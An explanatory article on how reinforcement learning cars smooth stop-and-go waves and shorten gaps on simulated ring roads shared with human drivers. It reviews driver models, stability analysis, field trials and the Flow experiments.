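# What reinforcement learning agents learn when rewarded for everyone's speed on ring roads shared with human drivers

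## Why cars on a ring road jam, and what the learning agents are asked to do

Mixed-autonomy traffic is road traffic in which automated controllers drive some of the vehicles and people drive the rest. Since 2017 researchers have studied it with reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score. They place a few learning cars among simulated human drivers on a small closed circuit, score them on the speed of every car, and report behaviours that nobody programmed. The learning cars smooth out stop-and-go waves, follow one another in tight strings, spread themselves across lanes and lead other cars through a crossing in a group. Kreidieh, Zhao and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Learning Generalizable Multi-Lane Mixed-Autonomy Behaviors in Single Lane Representations of Traffic* that these behaviours "lend little insight" into what large,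 real networks need. Two of the four, Abdul Rahman Kreidieh and Alexandre Bayen, had also worked on the first of these experiments.

Most of the experiments take place on a ring road, which in this literature means a circular track of fixed length rather than an orbital motorway. The number of vehicles is also fixed, because none enter or leave.

### A jam with no bottleneck

People usually blame a traffic jam on something specific, such as an on-ramp, a tunnel or an accident. In the 1990s physicists began to treat traffic as a system of many interacting particles, and their models produced jams with no such cause whenever the density of cars rose above a critical value. Sugiyama, Fukui and colleagues (2008), in *Traffic jams without bottlenecks*, tested this prediction with real cars on a flat circular track at a Japanese automotive college. They put 22 cars on the 230 m circumference, a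 number chosen to make uniform flow unstable according to one of those models.

The drivers began evenly spaced at about 30 km/h, with instructions only to follow the car ahead safely and try to hold that speed. They managed this for a while, but small differences in spacing appeared and grew. Three minutes into the run, five cars stood bunched together while the rest moved freely at about 40 km/h. Cars kept leaving the front of the bunch as others joined the back, so the jam moved against the direction of driving at roughly 20 km/h. Jams on real highways move backwards at about the same speed, and Sugiyama and colleagues showed the match by comparing their result with vehicle traces from a 1967 aerial photograph of a highway. A band of slow or stopped cars that moves backwards in this way is called a stop-and-go wave.

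The 2008 experiment covered too narrow a range of densities to locate the threshold. To find it, Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013), in *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, ran 19 sessions in the Nagoya Dome, an indoor baseball stadium. They varied only the density, putting between 10 and 40 identical cars on a 314 m circle with a laser scanner at the centre. Traffic flowed smoothly with up to 25 cars, and jams began to form at 28, which puts the critical density between 0.08 and 0.09 cars per metre. The density in the 2008 experiment was higher, at 0.096. Between 28 and 30 cars, the team saw both smooth and jammed flow at the same density, which suggests that even flow in this range can last for some time before something disturbs it.

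The threshold on a Japanese expressway is much lower, about 0.025 cars per metre, but free-flowing traffic there moves at about 120 km/h, compared with 40 km/h in the stadium. Drivers going three times as fast need about three times the room, so Tadaki and colleagues regard the two thresholds as consistent.

On the first day of the stadium experiment, the drivers were extremely cautious, and their speeds did not vary more as density rose, unlike on real roads. The team set aside that day's main sessions and analysed the second day's, together with a few warm-up runs. Whether a crowded circle jams therefore depends on how people drive as well as on density, and a simulation uses a formula to represent how they drive.

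### The simulated driver

Most of the learning experiments use the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, which gives a driver's acceleration from three quantities: the driver's own speed, the bumper-to-bumper gap to the car ahead, and the rate at which the driver is closing that gap. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, a paper from 2000, set the model out and used it to reproduce jams recorded on German freeways. Write v for the car's speed, s for the gap, and Δv for the approach rate, which is the car's own speed minus the leader's. Then

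acceleration = a · [ 1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (d/s)² ]

where d, the gap the driver would like to have at that moment, is

d = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv / (2·√(a·b))

The remaining symbols are fixed numbers that describe the driver. Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues (2017), in *Flow*, the article that introduced the software behind many of the ring-road experiments, used these:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| v₀ | speed the driver would choose on an empty road | 30 m/s |
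| T | time gap the driver keeps to the car ahead | 1 s |
| a | maximum acceleration | 1 m/s² |
| b | comfortable braking rate | 1.5 m/s² |
| δ | exponent that sets how acceleration fades near v₀ | 4 |
| s₀ | gap kept at a standstill | 2 m |

The 1 in the bracket represents the driver's tendency to accelerate. When a car starts from a standstill on an empty road, the other two terms vanish and it accelerates at the full rate a. The term (v/v₀)^δ reduces that acceleration to zero as the car approaches v₀, the speed its driver would choose on an empty road. At the speeds cars reach on a crowded ring, this term is less than 0.001 and hardly matters.

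The term (d/s)² makes the car brake. It is negligible when the actual gap s is much larger than the desired gap d, and it cancels the car's tendency to accelerate when the two are equal. If the actual gap shrinks to half the desired one, the term equals 4 and the car brakes at about 3 m/s².

The desired gap has a part for standing still (s₀), a part that grows with speed (the distance covered in time T), and a part for closing in. A car that travels at 5 m/s and gains on its leader at 1 m/s wants about 2 m more than it would if both held the same speed. Because of this last part the simulated driver brakes early when approaching a slower car, and Treiber and colleagues credit it with keeping the model free of collisions. The *Flow* version adds a floor, so that the desired gap never drops below s₀ when the leader is pulling away. (Its printed formula uses the rate at which the gap opens,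 where the original has the rate at which it closes. The original sign is the one that makes sense.)

Treiber and colleagues chose different values for German freeways, including a time gap of 1.6 s and a maximum acceleration of 0.73 m/s². They found that simulated traffic becomes less stable when drivers leave shorter time gaps, accelerate more weakly, or are comfortable braking harder. Drivers in *Flow* follow more closely than theirs, which makes jams more likely, but also accelerate faster, which makes jams less likely.

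### The speed of uniform flow

Uniform flow is the state in which all vehicles keep the same constant speed and the human-driven ones keep equal gaps. The IDM fixes what that speed is. Set the acceleration and the approach rate to zero, and the formula reduces to

s = (s₀ + v·T) / √(1 − (v/v₀)⁴)

On a crowded ring the square root is nearly 1, so the speed is approximately the gap minus 2 m, divided by 1 second.

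On a 260 m ring, 22 cars, each 5 m long, occupy 110 m and leave 150 m to share among 22 gaps, or 6.82 m each. The uniform-flow speed is then about 4.82 m/s. On a 230 m ring, the length of the 2008 track, the gaps are 5.45 m and the speed is about 3.45 m/s. With a time gap of one second, each extra metre of gap raises the uniform-flow speed by very nearly 1 m/s.

These speeds are low. Cars on the simulated 230 m ring travel at about 12 km/h, whereas drivers in the 2008 Japanese experiment started out at 30 km/h with the same number of cars on the same length of road. The simulated drivers leave far more time between themselves and the car ahead than the real ones did. The simulation shares the experiment's layout and, as the next step shows, its instability, but not its speeds.

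### Why uniform flow does not last

The arithmetic above allows 22 simulated cars to circle at 4.82 m/s forever. Whether they do depends on what happens after small disturbances, which always occur because the experimenters add random noise to each simulated driver's acceleration.

Zheng, Wang and Li (2018), in *Smoothing Traffic Flow via Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, analyse this by linearising the driver model, which means replacing it with a straight-line approximation that holds close to uniform flow. Each driver's acceleration then depends on three small deviations:

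acceleration = α₁ · (gap deviation) − α₂ · (own speed deviation) + α₃ · (leader's speed deviation)

All three coefficients are positive because drivers speed up when the gap is longer than usual or the leader is faster than usual, and slow down when their own speed is higher than usual. For the IDM at uniform flow on the 260 m ring, α₁ is about 0.293, α₂ about 0.870 and α₃ about 0.577 (in units of metres and seconds).

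Now let the leader's speed rise and fall gently, with angular frequency ω. The follower's speed will rise and fall at the same frequency, and the square of the ratio between the two swings is

(α₁² + α₃²ω²) / ((α₁ − ω²)² + α₂²ω²)

If this is above 1 for some frequency, the follower exaggerates the leader's movement. A little algebra shows that it stays at or below 1 for every frequency exactly when

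α₂² − α₃² − 2α₁ ≥ 0

a condition that Zheng and colleagues credit to earlier work by Cui and colleagues. When the expression is negative, each driver in a line amplifies slow changes of speed made by the driver ahead, and traffic engineers call the line string unstable. At 260 m the sum is 0.758 − 0.332 − 0.586, or about −0.16. At 230 m it is about −0.22. Both rings are string unstable, and the more crowded one is worse.

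The condition depends on how drivers respond when the car ahead slows. A driver who responds mainly to differences in speed (large α₂) starts to brake as soon as a difference appears, while a driver who responds strongly to the gap (large α₁) leaves much of the correction until the gap has already closed up. By the time this second driver has matched the speed of the car ahead, the gap is too short, and the driver must go slower than that car for a while to reopen it. The next driver back therefore faces a larger drop in speed than the original one.

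On a 260 m ring, each car amplifies the speed swings of the car ahead by at most about 3 per cent, and only when a swing takes longer than about 16 seconds per cycle. Over 21 followers, 3 per cent per car compounds to a swing nearly twice the size of the original. The last follower is directly in front of the first car, so the larger disturbance returns to the driver who caused it.

This test describes very long lines of cars, so it is not exact for a small ring. *Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) shows that an infinitely long ring of identical vehicles is stable under the same condition as a line of them on an open road, which formally justifies using a ring to stand in for a highway. *Stabilizing Traffic Flow Via Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that the test becomes exact for a ring only as the number of vehicles grows extremely large. On a ring of ordinary size, only disturbances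 that fit a whole number of times around the circle can persist, and a ring with few enough cars may be too short for the long, slow disturbances that grow.

Twenty-two cars on the 260 m ring are enough for a small disturbance to grow. The linearised equations have exactly one kind of growing disturbance, with one slow patch and one fast patch spread around the whole circle, and it doubles in size about every 34 seconds. Patterns with two or more slow patches die away, which is consistent with the ring settling into one jam.

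The growth eventually stops, since a car cannot go slower than a standstill. Wu and colleagues describe the end state as a stable limit cycle, a repeating pattern that the system approaches from nearby states and returns to after a disturbance. Uniform flow is an unstable equilibrium of the equations, so any small disturbance carries the traffic away from it. Without intervention, simulated human drivers therefore settle into the stop-and-go wave, where they travel more slowly on average than in uniform flow.

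Treiber and colleagues simulated the IDM on a circular road and found that traffic flow was stable when cars were sparse and unstable at intermediate densities. Between these two ranges, small disturbances faded but large ones grew into jams. Tadaki and colleagues saw similar behaviour with 28 to 30 real cars. The simulated jams moved backwards at about 15 km/h, somewhat slower than those in the two Japanese experiments.

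This analysis gives two reference speeds at each density for the learning experiments. Wu and colleagues treat the average speed in the stop-and-go wave as a lower bound, because a controller that did worse could hand over to a human driver. They treat the uniform-flow speed as an approximate upper bound, since they calculate it for a ring of human drivers only and an automated vehicle need not keep the gap that the IDM prescribes. A learning car can therefore raise the average speed by at most about the difference between the two. Zheng and colleagues proved that a single automated vehicle is enough, in principle, to stabilise the ring.

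### Observation, action and reward

The experiments run in SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility), an open-source traffic simulator that models each vehicle separately. The ring simulations advance in steps of a tenth of a second. At each step, the human-driven cars follow the IDM plus noise, and the automated vehicles (AVs) follow whatever rule the experimenters have assigned them.

In reinforcement learning that rule is the policy, which takes in an observation and returns an action. On the basic ring the observation is only the car's speed, the gap ahead, and the leader's speed relative to its own, all of which a car could measure with its own sensors. The action is an acceleration, and on a road with several lanes it can include a lane change. The policy is a neural network, sometimes a tiny one, such as a network in *Flow* with two hidden layers of three units each.

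After every step the simulator returns a reward, a single number, and training changes the network to increase the total reward over a run. The experiments use policy gradient methods, in which the policy assigns probabilities to a range of accelerations, so it tries slightly different ones each time. After a batch of simulated runs, the algorithm uses the rewards that followed each action to adjust the network, making the more successful actions more probable, and then runs a new batch. The algorithm in *Flow*, Trust Region Policy Optimization, also limits how far the policy can shift in one adjustment, which keeps training steady.

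*Flow* gives each step's reward 0.999 times the weight of the previous step's, so a reward about 69 seconds away counts half as much as an immediate one. An agent can therefore gain from braking now if that makes traffic smoother a minute later.

The algorithm never receives the IDM formula or the stability condition. It learns how the simulated drivers behave only by driving among them, so researchers call the approach model-free.

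The reward is where the experimenters state what they want. The system-wide reward at each step is the average speed of all n vehicles on the ring, human-driven and automated:

reward = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

Yan, Kreidieh and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Automatic Control of Vehicular Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, call this the "global" reward and note that maximising it over a run amounts to maximising the total distance all the cars cover. Their alternative, the "greedy" reward, is the automated vehicle's own speed.

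The system-wide reward often includes other terms. In *Flow* it is a weighted combination of average speed and a penalty for accelerating. Yan and colleagues object to such additions, including several in their own earlier papers, because a penalty on acceleration and braking nudges the car towards constant speed, which is part of the solution the agent is supposed to find by itself. Their version leaves the penalty out.

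*Emergent Behaviors in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2017) introduced the word "emergent" to the subject. Here it means behaviour that neither the reward nor the code specifies. A reward based only on the average speed of 22 cars specifies nothing about waves, gaps, lanes or neighbours, so if a car trained on it learns to hang back from the car ahead until a jam dissolves, that behaviour is emergent. If the reward also penalises acceleration, it partly specifies steady driving, and the claim of emergence is weaker.

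Emergent behaviours can be ones that engineers have already designed by hand. Wu and colleagues count it as a success of the method that their agents arrived at two of these, stabilisation and platooning (driving in a string with short gaps). Emergent behaviours can also depend on the set-up. Wu and colleagues report that at their simulated crossing, a single learning car spaced the vehicles efficiently by exploiting how human drivers behave, and on these roads the IDM simulates the human drivers.

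## One learning car on a single-lane ring

The learning experiments followed a test with real cars. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) repeated the 2008 Japanese experiment with a computer that could take over the speed of one car. They used a 260 m single-lane circular track, longer than the Japanese one because American cars are longer, and put 21 or 22 saloons, minivans and pickup trucks on it. A trained driver always steered the car with the computer, and University of Arizona employees drove the others.

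The team told the other drivers to imagine rush hour and to focus on catching up whenever a gap opened ahead. This kept them from smoothing the traffic themselves, so that any improvement could be attributed to the controlled car. The instruction probably also made waves more likely. Waves appeared in all three runs, between 55 and 161 seconds after the start, and the team let each one continue for at least 45 seconds before switching on the control.

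### Two hand-written controllers

Both of the team's controllers aim to drive the car steadily at the average speed of the traffic, so that it covers the same distance as its neighbours without their braking and accelerating. The controllers differ in how they obtain that average speed.

FollowerStopper receives it from outside. An observer chooses a desired speed U, and the car drives at U whenever the gap ahead is long enough. To decide what is long enough, the controller compares the gap with three thresholds, each of the form

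threshold = c + (closing speed)² / (2·d)

where c is 4.5, 5.25 or 6 m and d is a braking rate of 1.5, 1 or 0.5 m/s². The second part is the distance the car needs to lose its closing speed at that braking rate. Above the longest threshold the car drives at U. As the gap shrinks towards the middle threshold, the commanded speed falls from U to the leader's speed, and from there it falls to zero at the shortest. If the car is not gaining on its leader, all three thresholds are 6 m or less and the controller rarely intervenes. If it is gaining at 3 m/s, they rise to 7.5, 9.75 and 15 m.

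The other controller, proportional-integral (PI) control with saturation, needs no observer. It takes U to be the car's own average speed over the last 38 seconds, about one lap. When the gap exceeds 7 m, it adds a little speed to catch up, rising to an extra 1 m/s at 30 m. At gaps of about 4 m or less, it matches the leader's speed instead of using U, and between about 4 and 6 m it blends the two. These limits at short and long gaps are the "saturation".

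In a third run, the trained driver controlled the car manually, imitating FollowerStopper by aiming for a speed an observer called out. The table gives figures for all the cars on the ring while the wave was running and during the best period of control.

| Control | Cars | Spread of speeds (standard deviation, m/s) | Fuel (litres per 100 km) | Hard braking (events per car per km) | Cars passing per hour |
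|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FollowerStopper | 21 | 3.31 → 0.64 | 24.6 → 14.1 | 8.58 → 0.12 | 1,827 → 2,085 |
| Trained driver | 21 | 2.36 → 1.19 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 1,828 → 2,008 |
| PI with saturation | 22 | 3.85 → 1.74 | 29.0 → 20.9 | 9.66 → 2.47 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

Fuel use across the whole ring fell by 42.5 per cent with FollowerStopper, 22.1 per cent with the human imitator and 28.1 per cent with the PI controller. Later papers usually cite the 42.5 per cent figure, the most favourable of the three. It comes from a 55-second period with U at 7.5 m/s. When the team returned to that setting later in the same run, after a new wave had formed, fuel use was 16.7 litres, about 32 per cent below the level in the original wave. The PI controller reduced fuel use and braking, but slightly fewer cars passed per hour than during the wave. Before the wave formed in that run, traffic had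 moved faster and used less fuel than it did under the controller.

Each controller had only one run, but there is good evidence that the controlled car suppressed the wave, because in the first two runs the wave came back soon after the car returned to ordinary driving.

### How a steady car absorbs a wave

FollowerStopper also failed for a while, when the observer raised U from 7.5 to 8 m/s. The controlled car was then set to go faster than the traffic, so it caught up with its leader and had to brake, and the wave reappeared. The wave faded again when U returned to 7.5 m/s. To suppress the wave, the car needs spare room ahead as well as a steady speed.

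Suppose it has both, and a wave reaches the car in front:

1. The leader brakes. A human follower would brake too, and slightly harder. The controlled car keeps its speed and lets the gap shrink.
2. The leader accelerates out of the wave. The gap grows again, and the controlled car does not chase it.
3. The driver behind the controlled car has had a steady car to follow the whole time and has no reason to brake. Neither does the next driver back, so smooth traffic spreads backwards from the controlled car.
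4. Any part of the wave that was already behind the controlled car continues backwards around the ring until it arrives from the front. The controlled car absorbs it there.

The gap a car needs to absorb a wave depends on the wave's size. On the simulated 260 m ring from the previous section, a small wave reaches the same car about every 25 seconds. If the leader's speed varies by 1 m/s either side of its average over that time, the gap to a follower holding that average speed varies by about 4 m either way, which the ordinary gap of 6.8 m can cover. If the leader alternates between a standstill and 8 m/s, the gap varies by about 16 m either way, so the controlled car must first open a much longer gap or absorb only part of the wave on each pass.

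The controlled car can often damp out a swing in speed by absorbing only part of it. A small swing at most about doubles as it travels back through the 21 simulated human drivers, so if the controlled car passes on less than about half of what reaches it, the swing shrinks with every lap.

The ring has a fixed length, so any spare room for the controlled car shrinks the other cars' gaps. If it takes 10 m more than its equal share of the simulated 260 m ring, each of the other 21 cars loses about half a metre of gap, and the whole ring slows by about 0.5 m/s. Choosing a steady speed for the controlled car therefore sets its gap. It has spare room if that speed is slightly below uniform flow, but not if it is above.

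### The Flow experiment

Wu and colleagues moved this problem into simulation and had a network learn the rule, which Stern and colleagues had written by hand. Each training run started with 22 cars, evenly spaced and at rest, on a ring of random length between 220 and 270 m. One was the learning car, and the other 21 followed the IDM with random noise. The learning car also followed the IDM for the first 75 seconds of each 300-second run, so that a wave had time to form before the network took over.

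Wu and colleagues trained two kinds of network on the car's three observations (its speed, its gap and the leader's relative speed). The first was the tiny network with two layers of three units, which has no memory and uses 28 adjustable numbers to produce an acceleration. The second was a gated recurrent unit (GRU) network with five units, which carries information forward from earlier moments. Training used six million samples of a tenth of a second each, about a week of simulated driving, and took six hours on three laptop-class processors. The reward was the average speed of all the cars minus the acceleration penalty.

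For testing, Wu and colleagues widened the range of ring lengths to 210–290 m and averaged the speed over the last 100 seconds of ten runs at each length. Both networks kept traffic close to the uniform-flow speed at every length, including on rings shorter and longer than any in training. On the 260 m ring they brought traffic close to the 4.82 m/s of uniform flow, and the GRU did so fastest. FollowerStopper settled at 4.15 m/s, about 14 per cent lower, and the PI controller also fell short. Networks trained among noise-free drivers still dissolved the waves when Wu and colleagues added the noise back for the test.

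The network without memory succeeded even though the learning car cannot observe the length of the ring or the number of cars on it, and so cannot directly know what average speed to drive at. The PI controller needs 38 seconds of its own history to estimate that speed. But the memoryless network computes an acceleration from the same three inputs as the IDM, so it is itself a car-following formula with different responses. When traffic settles, such a formula ties speed to gap, as the IDM does for the human drivers. If the learned relation between speed and gap is close to the human one, the car will reach roughly the right speed on a ring of any length without estimating an average. This would also explain why the policy worked outside its training range.

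When Wu and colleagues let the car observe the whole ring, training took around 24 hours instead of six. They had expected less information to make learning harder. They left open why the result differed, but suggested that a smaller network needs fewer samples and that a learner given only the relevant inputs does not have to discover which ones to ignore.

The trained cars opened large gaps, and the one with the memoryless network opened the largest. Other drivers can't move into these gaps on a single-lane ring, but they would on a road with several lanes. Wu and colleagues suggest that designers take this into account when they choose a reward.

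They also report that the two hand-written controllers left much smaller gaps than the networks, which is difficult to reconcile with the speeds. If every car on the 260 m ring settles at FollowerStopper's 4.15 m/s, the 21 human drivers keep gaps of about 6.15 m, leaving about 21 m for the controlled car. At 4.82 m/s, the controlled car's gap is 6.8 m, the same as everyone else's. The learned cars' large gaps are consistent with their high average speeds only if the gaps are temporary, opening while the wave dissolves and closing afterwards.

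### Whether it beat every known controller

According to the abstract of *Flow*, the learned policies "surpass all known model-based controllers", which are rules that people derive from knowledge of the traffic. But the experiment compares the policies with only two such rules, both from Stern and colleagues, and neither performed as well as it could have.

FollowerStopper needs someone to supply the right target speed. In the field, an observer set it and changed it during the run. Wu and colleagues fixed it at 4.15 m/s for every ring length, because that was the highest value that dissolved the waves at 260 m. Under the IDM, the uniform-flow speed is below 4.15 m/s on any ring shorter than about 245 m. On those rings the controller, like Stern's car at 8 m/s, had a target faster than the traffic could go and no spare room. On the longest rings, where uniform flow exceeds 6 m/s, the same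 setting kept traffic slower than it could have gone. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the controller needs careful tuning, which they put outside the scope of their work.

The PI controller does adjust its own speed, but it kept the settings that Stern and colleagues chose for real drivers on a 260 m track. Those drivers were quite different from the simulated ones. In FollowerStopper's best period the 21 real cars averaged about 7.2 m/s, whereas 21 IDM drivers in uniform flow on the same track would drive at about 5.4 m/s. With these settings the PI controller did reasonably well at 260 m, but its performance fell quickly on shorter rings.

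The results therefore support a narrower claim, that a single learned policy, with no adjustment between rings, did better than two hand-written rules that nobody had retuned. This is still useful because the density of real traffic changes constantly and no observer is there to tell the car a new speed. The comparisons left out the optimal controller that Zheng and colleagues published in 2018, which *Flow* cites in its later version. Including it would not have been a like-for-like test, because that controller needs to know the position and speed of every car on the ring.

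*The Lord of the Ring Road* (2022) later made a broader comparison, testing ten control algorithms for automated vehicles in more than 3,000 simulations with the Flow software. The number of automated cars ranged from one to the entire ring, sometimes in a row and sometimes spread evenly among the human drivers. The paper measured the time to stabilise traffic, the longest gap, the total distance covered and fuel economy. The reinforcement learning controller improved traffic most consistently across all these arrangements, but it was not necessarily the best on every measure or with a single automated car. More automated cars generally helped, although one of the ten algorithms showed the opposite trend.

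Hand-written control has also been tested on a highway. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports that one car under such a controller reduced the oscillations in its lane on I-24 near Nashville.

### Average speed as the only reward

In *Flow*, the car learned to drive steadily partly because its reward penalized acceleration. Yan and colleagues repeated the experiment with average speed as the only reward.

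Their set-up was otherwise similar, with one automated car and the same three observations, on rings of 230 to 270 m. The network was larger, with three layers of 64 units. They trained one policy for all ring lengths at once and tuned only one setting of the learning algorithm, the discount factor, which determines how much later rewards count. Training took less than three hours on a 48-core machine.

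The car again learned to dissolve the wave at every ring length and settle at a constant speed. Yan and colleagues also retrained the *Flow* policy, with its penalty, in their own simulation, and the two policies performed about equally well. Steady driving on the single-lane ring is therefore an emergent behaviour in the strict sense. The car learned it because it raises the average speed among drivers like these.

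Yan and colleagues then found that a rule with one adjustable number, a target speed, was enough to describe what the network had learned. The car accelerates at three quarters of its maximum rate when it is below the target speed, brakes at three quarters of its maximum rate when it is above it, and otherwise does nothing. The simulator's built-in safety checks prevent most collisions. For each ring length, they searched exhaustively for the best target speed, and the learned policy nearly matched the resulting rule.

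The policy came close to a carefully tuned benchmark without knowing the length of the ring, which the hand-written rule needs. But given the right target speed, a three-line rule does at least as well as the network. *Flow* lacks this comparison because it gave FollowerStopper the same target speed on every ring. The driving itself is simple, so the learned policy's advantage on a single-lane ring lies in finding the right speed.

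### What control theory says about one car

This approach depends on a single car being able, in principle, to influence 21 others. Cui, Seibold and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilizing Traffic Flow via a Single Autonomous Vehicle*, were the first to analyse when one automated vehicle can stabilise the flow without any change in how people drive. They found that it can in idealised conditions with no random noise. Delle Monache, Liard and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback Control Algorithms for the Dissipation of Traffic Waves with Autonomous Vehicles*, extended the analysis to several standard driver models.

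Zheng and colleagues give the most complete answer. They describe the state of a ring of n cars by 2n numbers, the deviations of each car's gap and speed from uniform flow, and ask which of these the automated car can influence through its acceleration alone. A system is controllable if a suitable sequence of actions can bring it to any state. The ring is not controllable, because its length is fixed and the gaps must always add up to the same total. In general this is the only restriction, so with 22 cars the automated one can steer 43 independent combinations of the 44 numbers. For one special set of driver responses it can steer only 22, but the rest, apart from the fixed total, die away on their own. A system is stabilisable if the parts its controller cannot influence do not prevent it from settling, and a ring with one automated car always meets this condition, however many people are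 driving on it.

The same analysis shows that one car can raise the ring's speed slightly above that of uniform flow. If it follows its leader more closely than a person would, the human drivers have more room and choose to drive faster. In one simulation, Zheng and colleagues used this effect to raise the speed of a 20-car ring from 15 to 16 m/s.

On the crowded ring in *Flow*, the automated car can raise the speed only slightly by shortening its gap. Even if it kept no gap at all, the 21 other cars would share the 150 m of open road and travel at about 5.1 m/s, compared with 4.82 m/s in uniform flow. Shortening the gap also takes away room the car needs to absorb a wave.

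The theorem covers only small deviations from uniform flow and assumes that all human drivers respond identically and without delay. The learning car in *Flow*, by contrast, takes over in a wave that has had 75 seconds to form. The optimal controller that Zheng and colleagues derive from the theorem balances deviations in gap and speed against its own effort. It uses the gap and speed of every car on the ring, which no car could measure with its own sensors. In their simulations, this controller settled small disturbances in about half the time FollowerStopper took.

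A stabilisable ring can also be hard to stabilise. The time and effort the automated car needs to remove a disturbance both grow almost in proportion to the number of human drivers. In tests that allowed up to 300 seconds, the PI controller failed to stabilise rings of 65 or more cars. The way small amplifications compound may help explain why. A swing that grows by 3 per cent at each driver is about twenty times as large after 100 drivers, and the automated car, the only one that can absorb it, must then remove almost all of it.

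This is also why the usual definition of string stability is the wrong test for a ring with one automated car, where nearly every driver amplifies disturbances. *Traffic Flow on a Ring with a Single Autonomous Vehicle* replaces it with a less demanding condition, "weak ring stability", which explains the results of the field experiments. The paper also finds that holding the automated car to a stricter standard of string stability means allowing fewer human drivers per automated car.

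Zheng and colleagues found that their optimal controller needs about one automated car for every 20 human drivers to remove a disturbance within 30 seconds, close to the proportion on Stern's track. Placing two automated cars evenly around the ring roughly halves the time and effort each one needs.

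## Several learning cars on a single-lane ring

A single automated car can raise the speed of a crowded ring only slightly above that of uniform flow, because it can shorten only its own gap. Several can free up more road. In the abstract of *Emergent Behaviors*, presented at a robot learning conference in November 2017, Wu and colleagues credit stabilisation and platooning with exceeding "a theoretical velocity limit". According to the project page, the ring's average speed also rose as the team added automated cars.

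The fuller numbers are in *Flow*, where the same group describes a version of the experiment in detail.

### One policy for up to eleven cars

The ring was 230 m long and held 22 cars. Between three and eleven were AVs, which started in one unbroken string, and the rest followed the IDM. A single policy controlled all the AVs. It received the position and speed of every vehicle on the ring (44 numbers) and returned an acceleration for each AV. The network had hidden layers of 100, 50 and 25 units and about 11,000 parameters, compared with 28 parameters for the smallest network in the one-car experiment. The reward was nearly the same as in that experiment.

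The average speed settled at 3.70 m/s with three AVs and 4.44 m/s with eleven, compared with 3.45 m/s in uniform flow on this ring. Because the number of cars and the length of the road are fixed, flow rises in proportion to speed, from about 1,190 cars an hour past any point in uniform flow to 1,270 with three AVs and 1,530 with eleven.

### Why traffic can beat the limit

The uniform-flow speed assumes that every car keeps the gap a human driver would, so AVs that follow more closely can exceed it. The speeds Wu and colleagues report are enough to estimate how much the AVs shortened their gaps.

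The 22 cars leave 120 m of the ring free. At these speeds, a simulated human driver's desired gap is 2 m plus the distance covered in one second. At 4.44 m/s that is 6.44 m, so eleven human-driven cars take up about 71 m of the free road, leaving 49 m for the eleven AVs, or about 4.5 m each. At 3.70 m/s the desired gap is 5.70 m, so nineteen human-driven cars take up about 108 m, leaving less than 12 m for the three AVs.

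| AVs | Average speed (m/s) | Gap per human-driven car (m) | Gap per AV (m) | AV's gap divided by its speed (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform flow) | 3.45 | 5.45 | – | – |
| 3 | 3.70 | 5.70 | 3.9 | 1.05 |
| 11 | 4.44 | 6.44 | 4.5 | 1.01 |

The last column suggests a simple description of what the AVs learned. In both cases they travel about one second behind the car ahead, and they leave out the 2 m that the human drivers add for standing still. If k AVs follow exactly that rule, the gaps on the ring add up to

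22·v + 2·(22 − k) = 120

so v = (76 + 2k) / 22. This gives 3.73 m/s for three AVs and 4.45 m/s for eleven, within 0.03 m/s of the reported speeds. Each extra AV adds about 0.09 m/s. A ring made up entirely of such cars would travel at 5.45 m/s.

This calculation assumes perfectly steady traffic, but random noise in the simulated drivers' accelerations keeps the traffic from being quite steady. The estimate for the three AVs is also the less certain of the two, because they share the space left by the nineteen other cars, so a small error in the speed becomes a large error in their gaps.

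### Removing waves and closing gaps

Automated cars can improve a ring in two ways, both often called "smoothing". The first is to remove the wave, which brings traffic back up to uniform flow but no further. *Stabilizing Traffic with Autonomous Vehicles* (Wu, Bayen and Mehta, 2018) studies only this effect, using automated cars to make an otherwise string-unstable line of human drivers string stable. The second is to close gaps, which frees road for the other cars and so raises the ring's capacity, even where there is no wave.

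In the experiment with eleven AVs, removing the stop-and-go waves raised the speed to 3.45 m/s, and shorter gaps added another 0.99 m/s. Wu, Vinitsky and colleagues call this kind of gain "Tailgating speedup" in their August 2017 slides, *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*.

The two effects can conflict, because a car that follows closely has little room to absorb a wave. Even the small wave in the earlier example changes a steady follower's gap by about 4 m each way, so a lone car with a 4.5 m gap would at times be only about 0.5 m behind the car ahead.

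A string of AVs under one policy can avoid this by sharing the change in gap. If eleven cars each let their gap vary by less than 0.4 m, together they absorb the 4 m, and the last car in the string can hold a constant speed. The string also replaces drivers who would otherwise amplify the swing. By the same linear approximation as before, a swing at most about doubles on its way back through nineteen simulated drivers at 3.70 m/s, but grows by at most about 40 per cent through eleven drivers at 4.44 m/s. The larger string therefore has a smaller swing to absorb and more gaps to absorb it with, which may be why it could close up without bringing the wave back.

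### What the set-up contributes

The experimenters placed the AVs next to one another, and no car can overtake on a single lane, so the AVs were in a string from the start. The agents learned only to shorten the gaps. This still counts as emergent, since the reward does not include gaps, but the experiment does not show that separated automated cars will come together.

In steady traffic, speed depends only on the total of the gaps, so eleven AVs scattered among the human drivers would produce the same speed as a string of eleven if they kept the same 4.5 m gap. That gap would be harder to keep, because an AV behind a human driver has to react to whatever that driver does. Inside a string, the policy also controls the car ahead and can make all eleven cars brake at the same instant. But scattering the AVs would break up the long line of human drivers in which waves grow.

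The policy also used information that no car could collect with its own sensors. In practice, every vehicle, including the human-driven ones, would have to report its position and speed to a central computer, which would send commands back to the AVs. The one-car experiment needed no such system. Wu and colleagues describe the fully observed experiments as extensions that show what their software can do, and they list multi-agent learning, in which each car would be a separate learner, as one of several open research directions.

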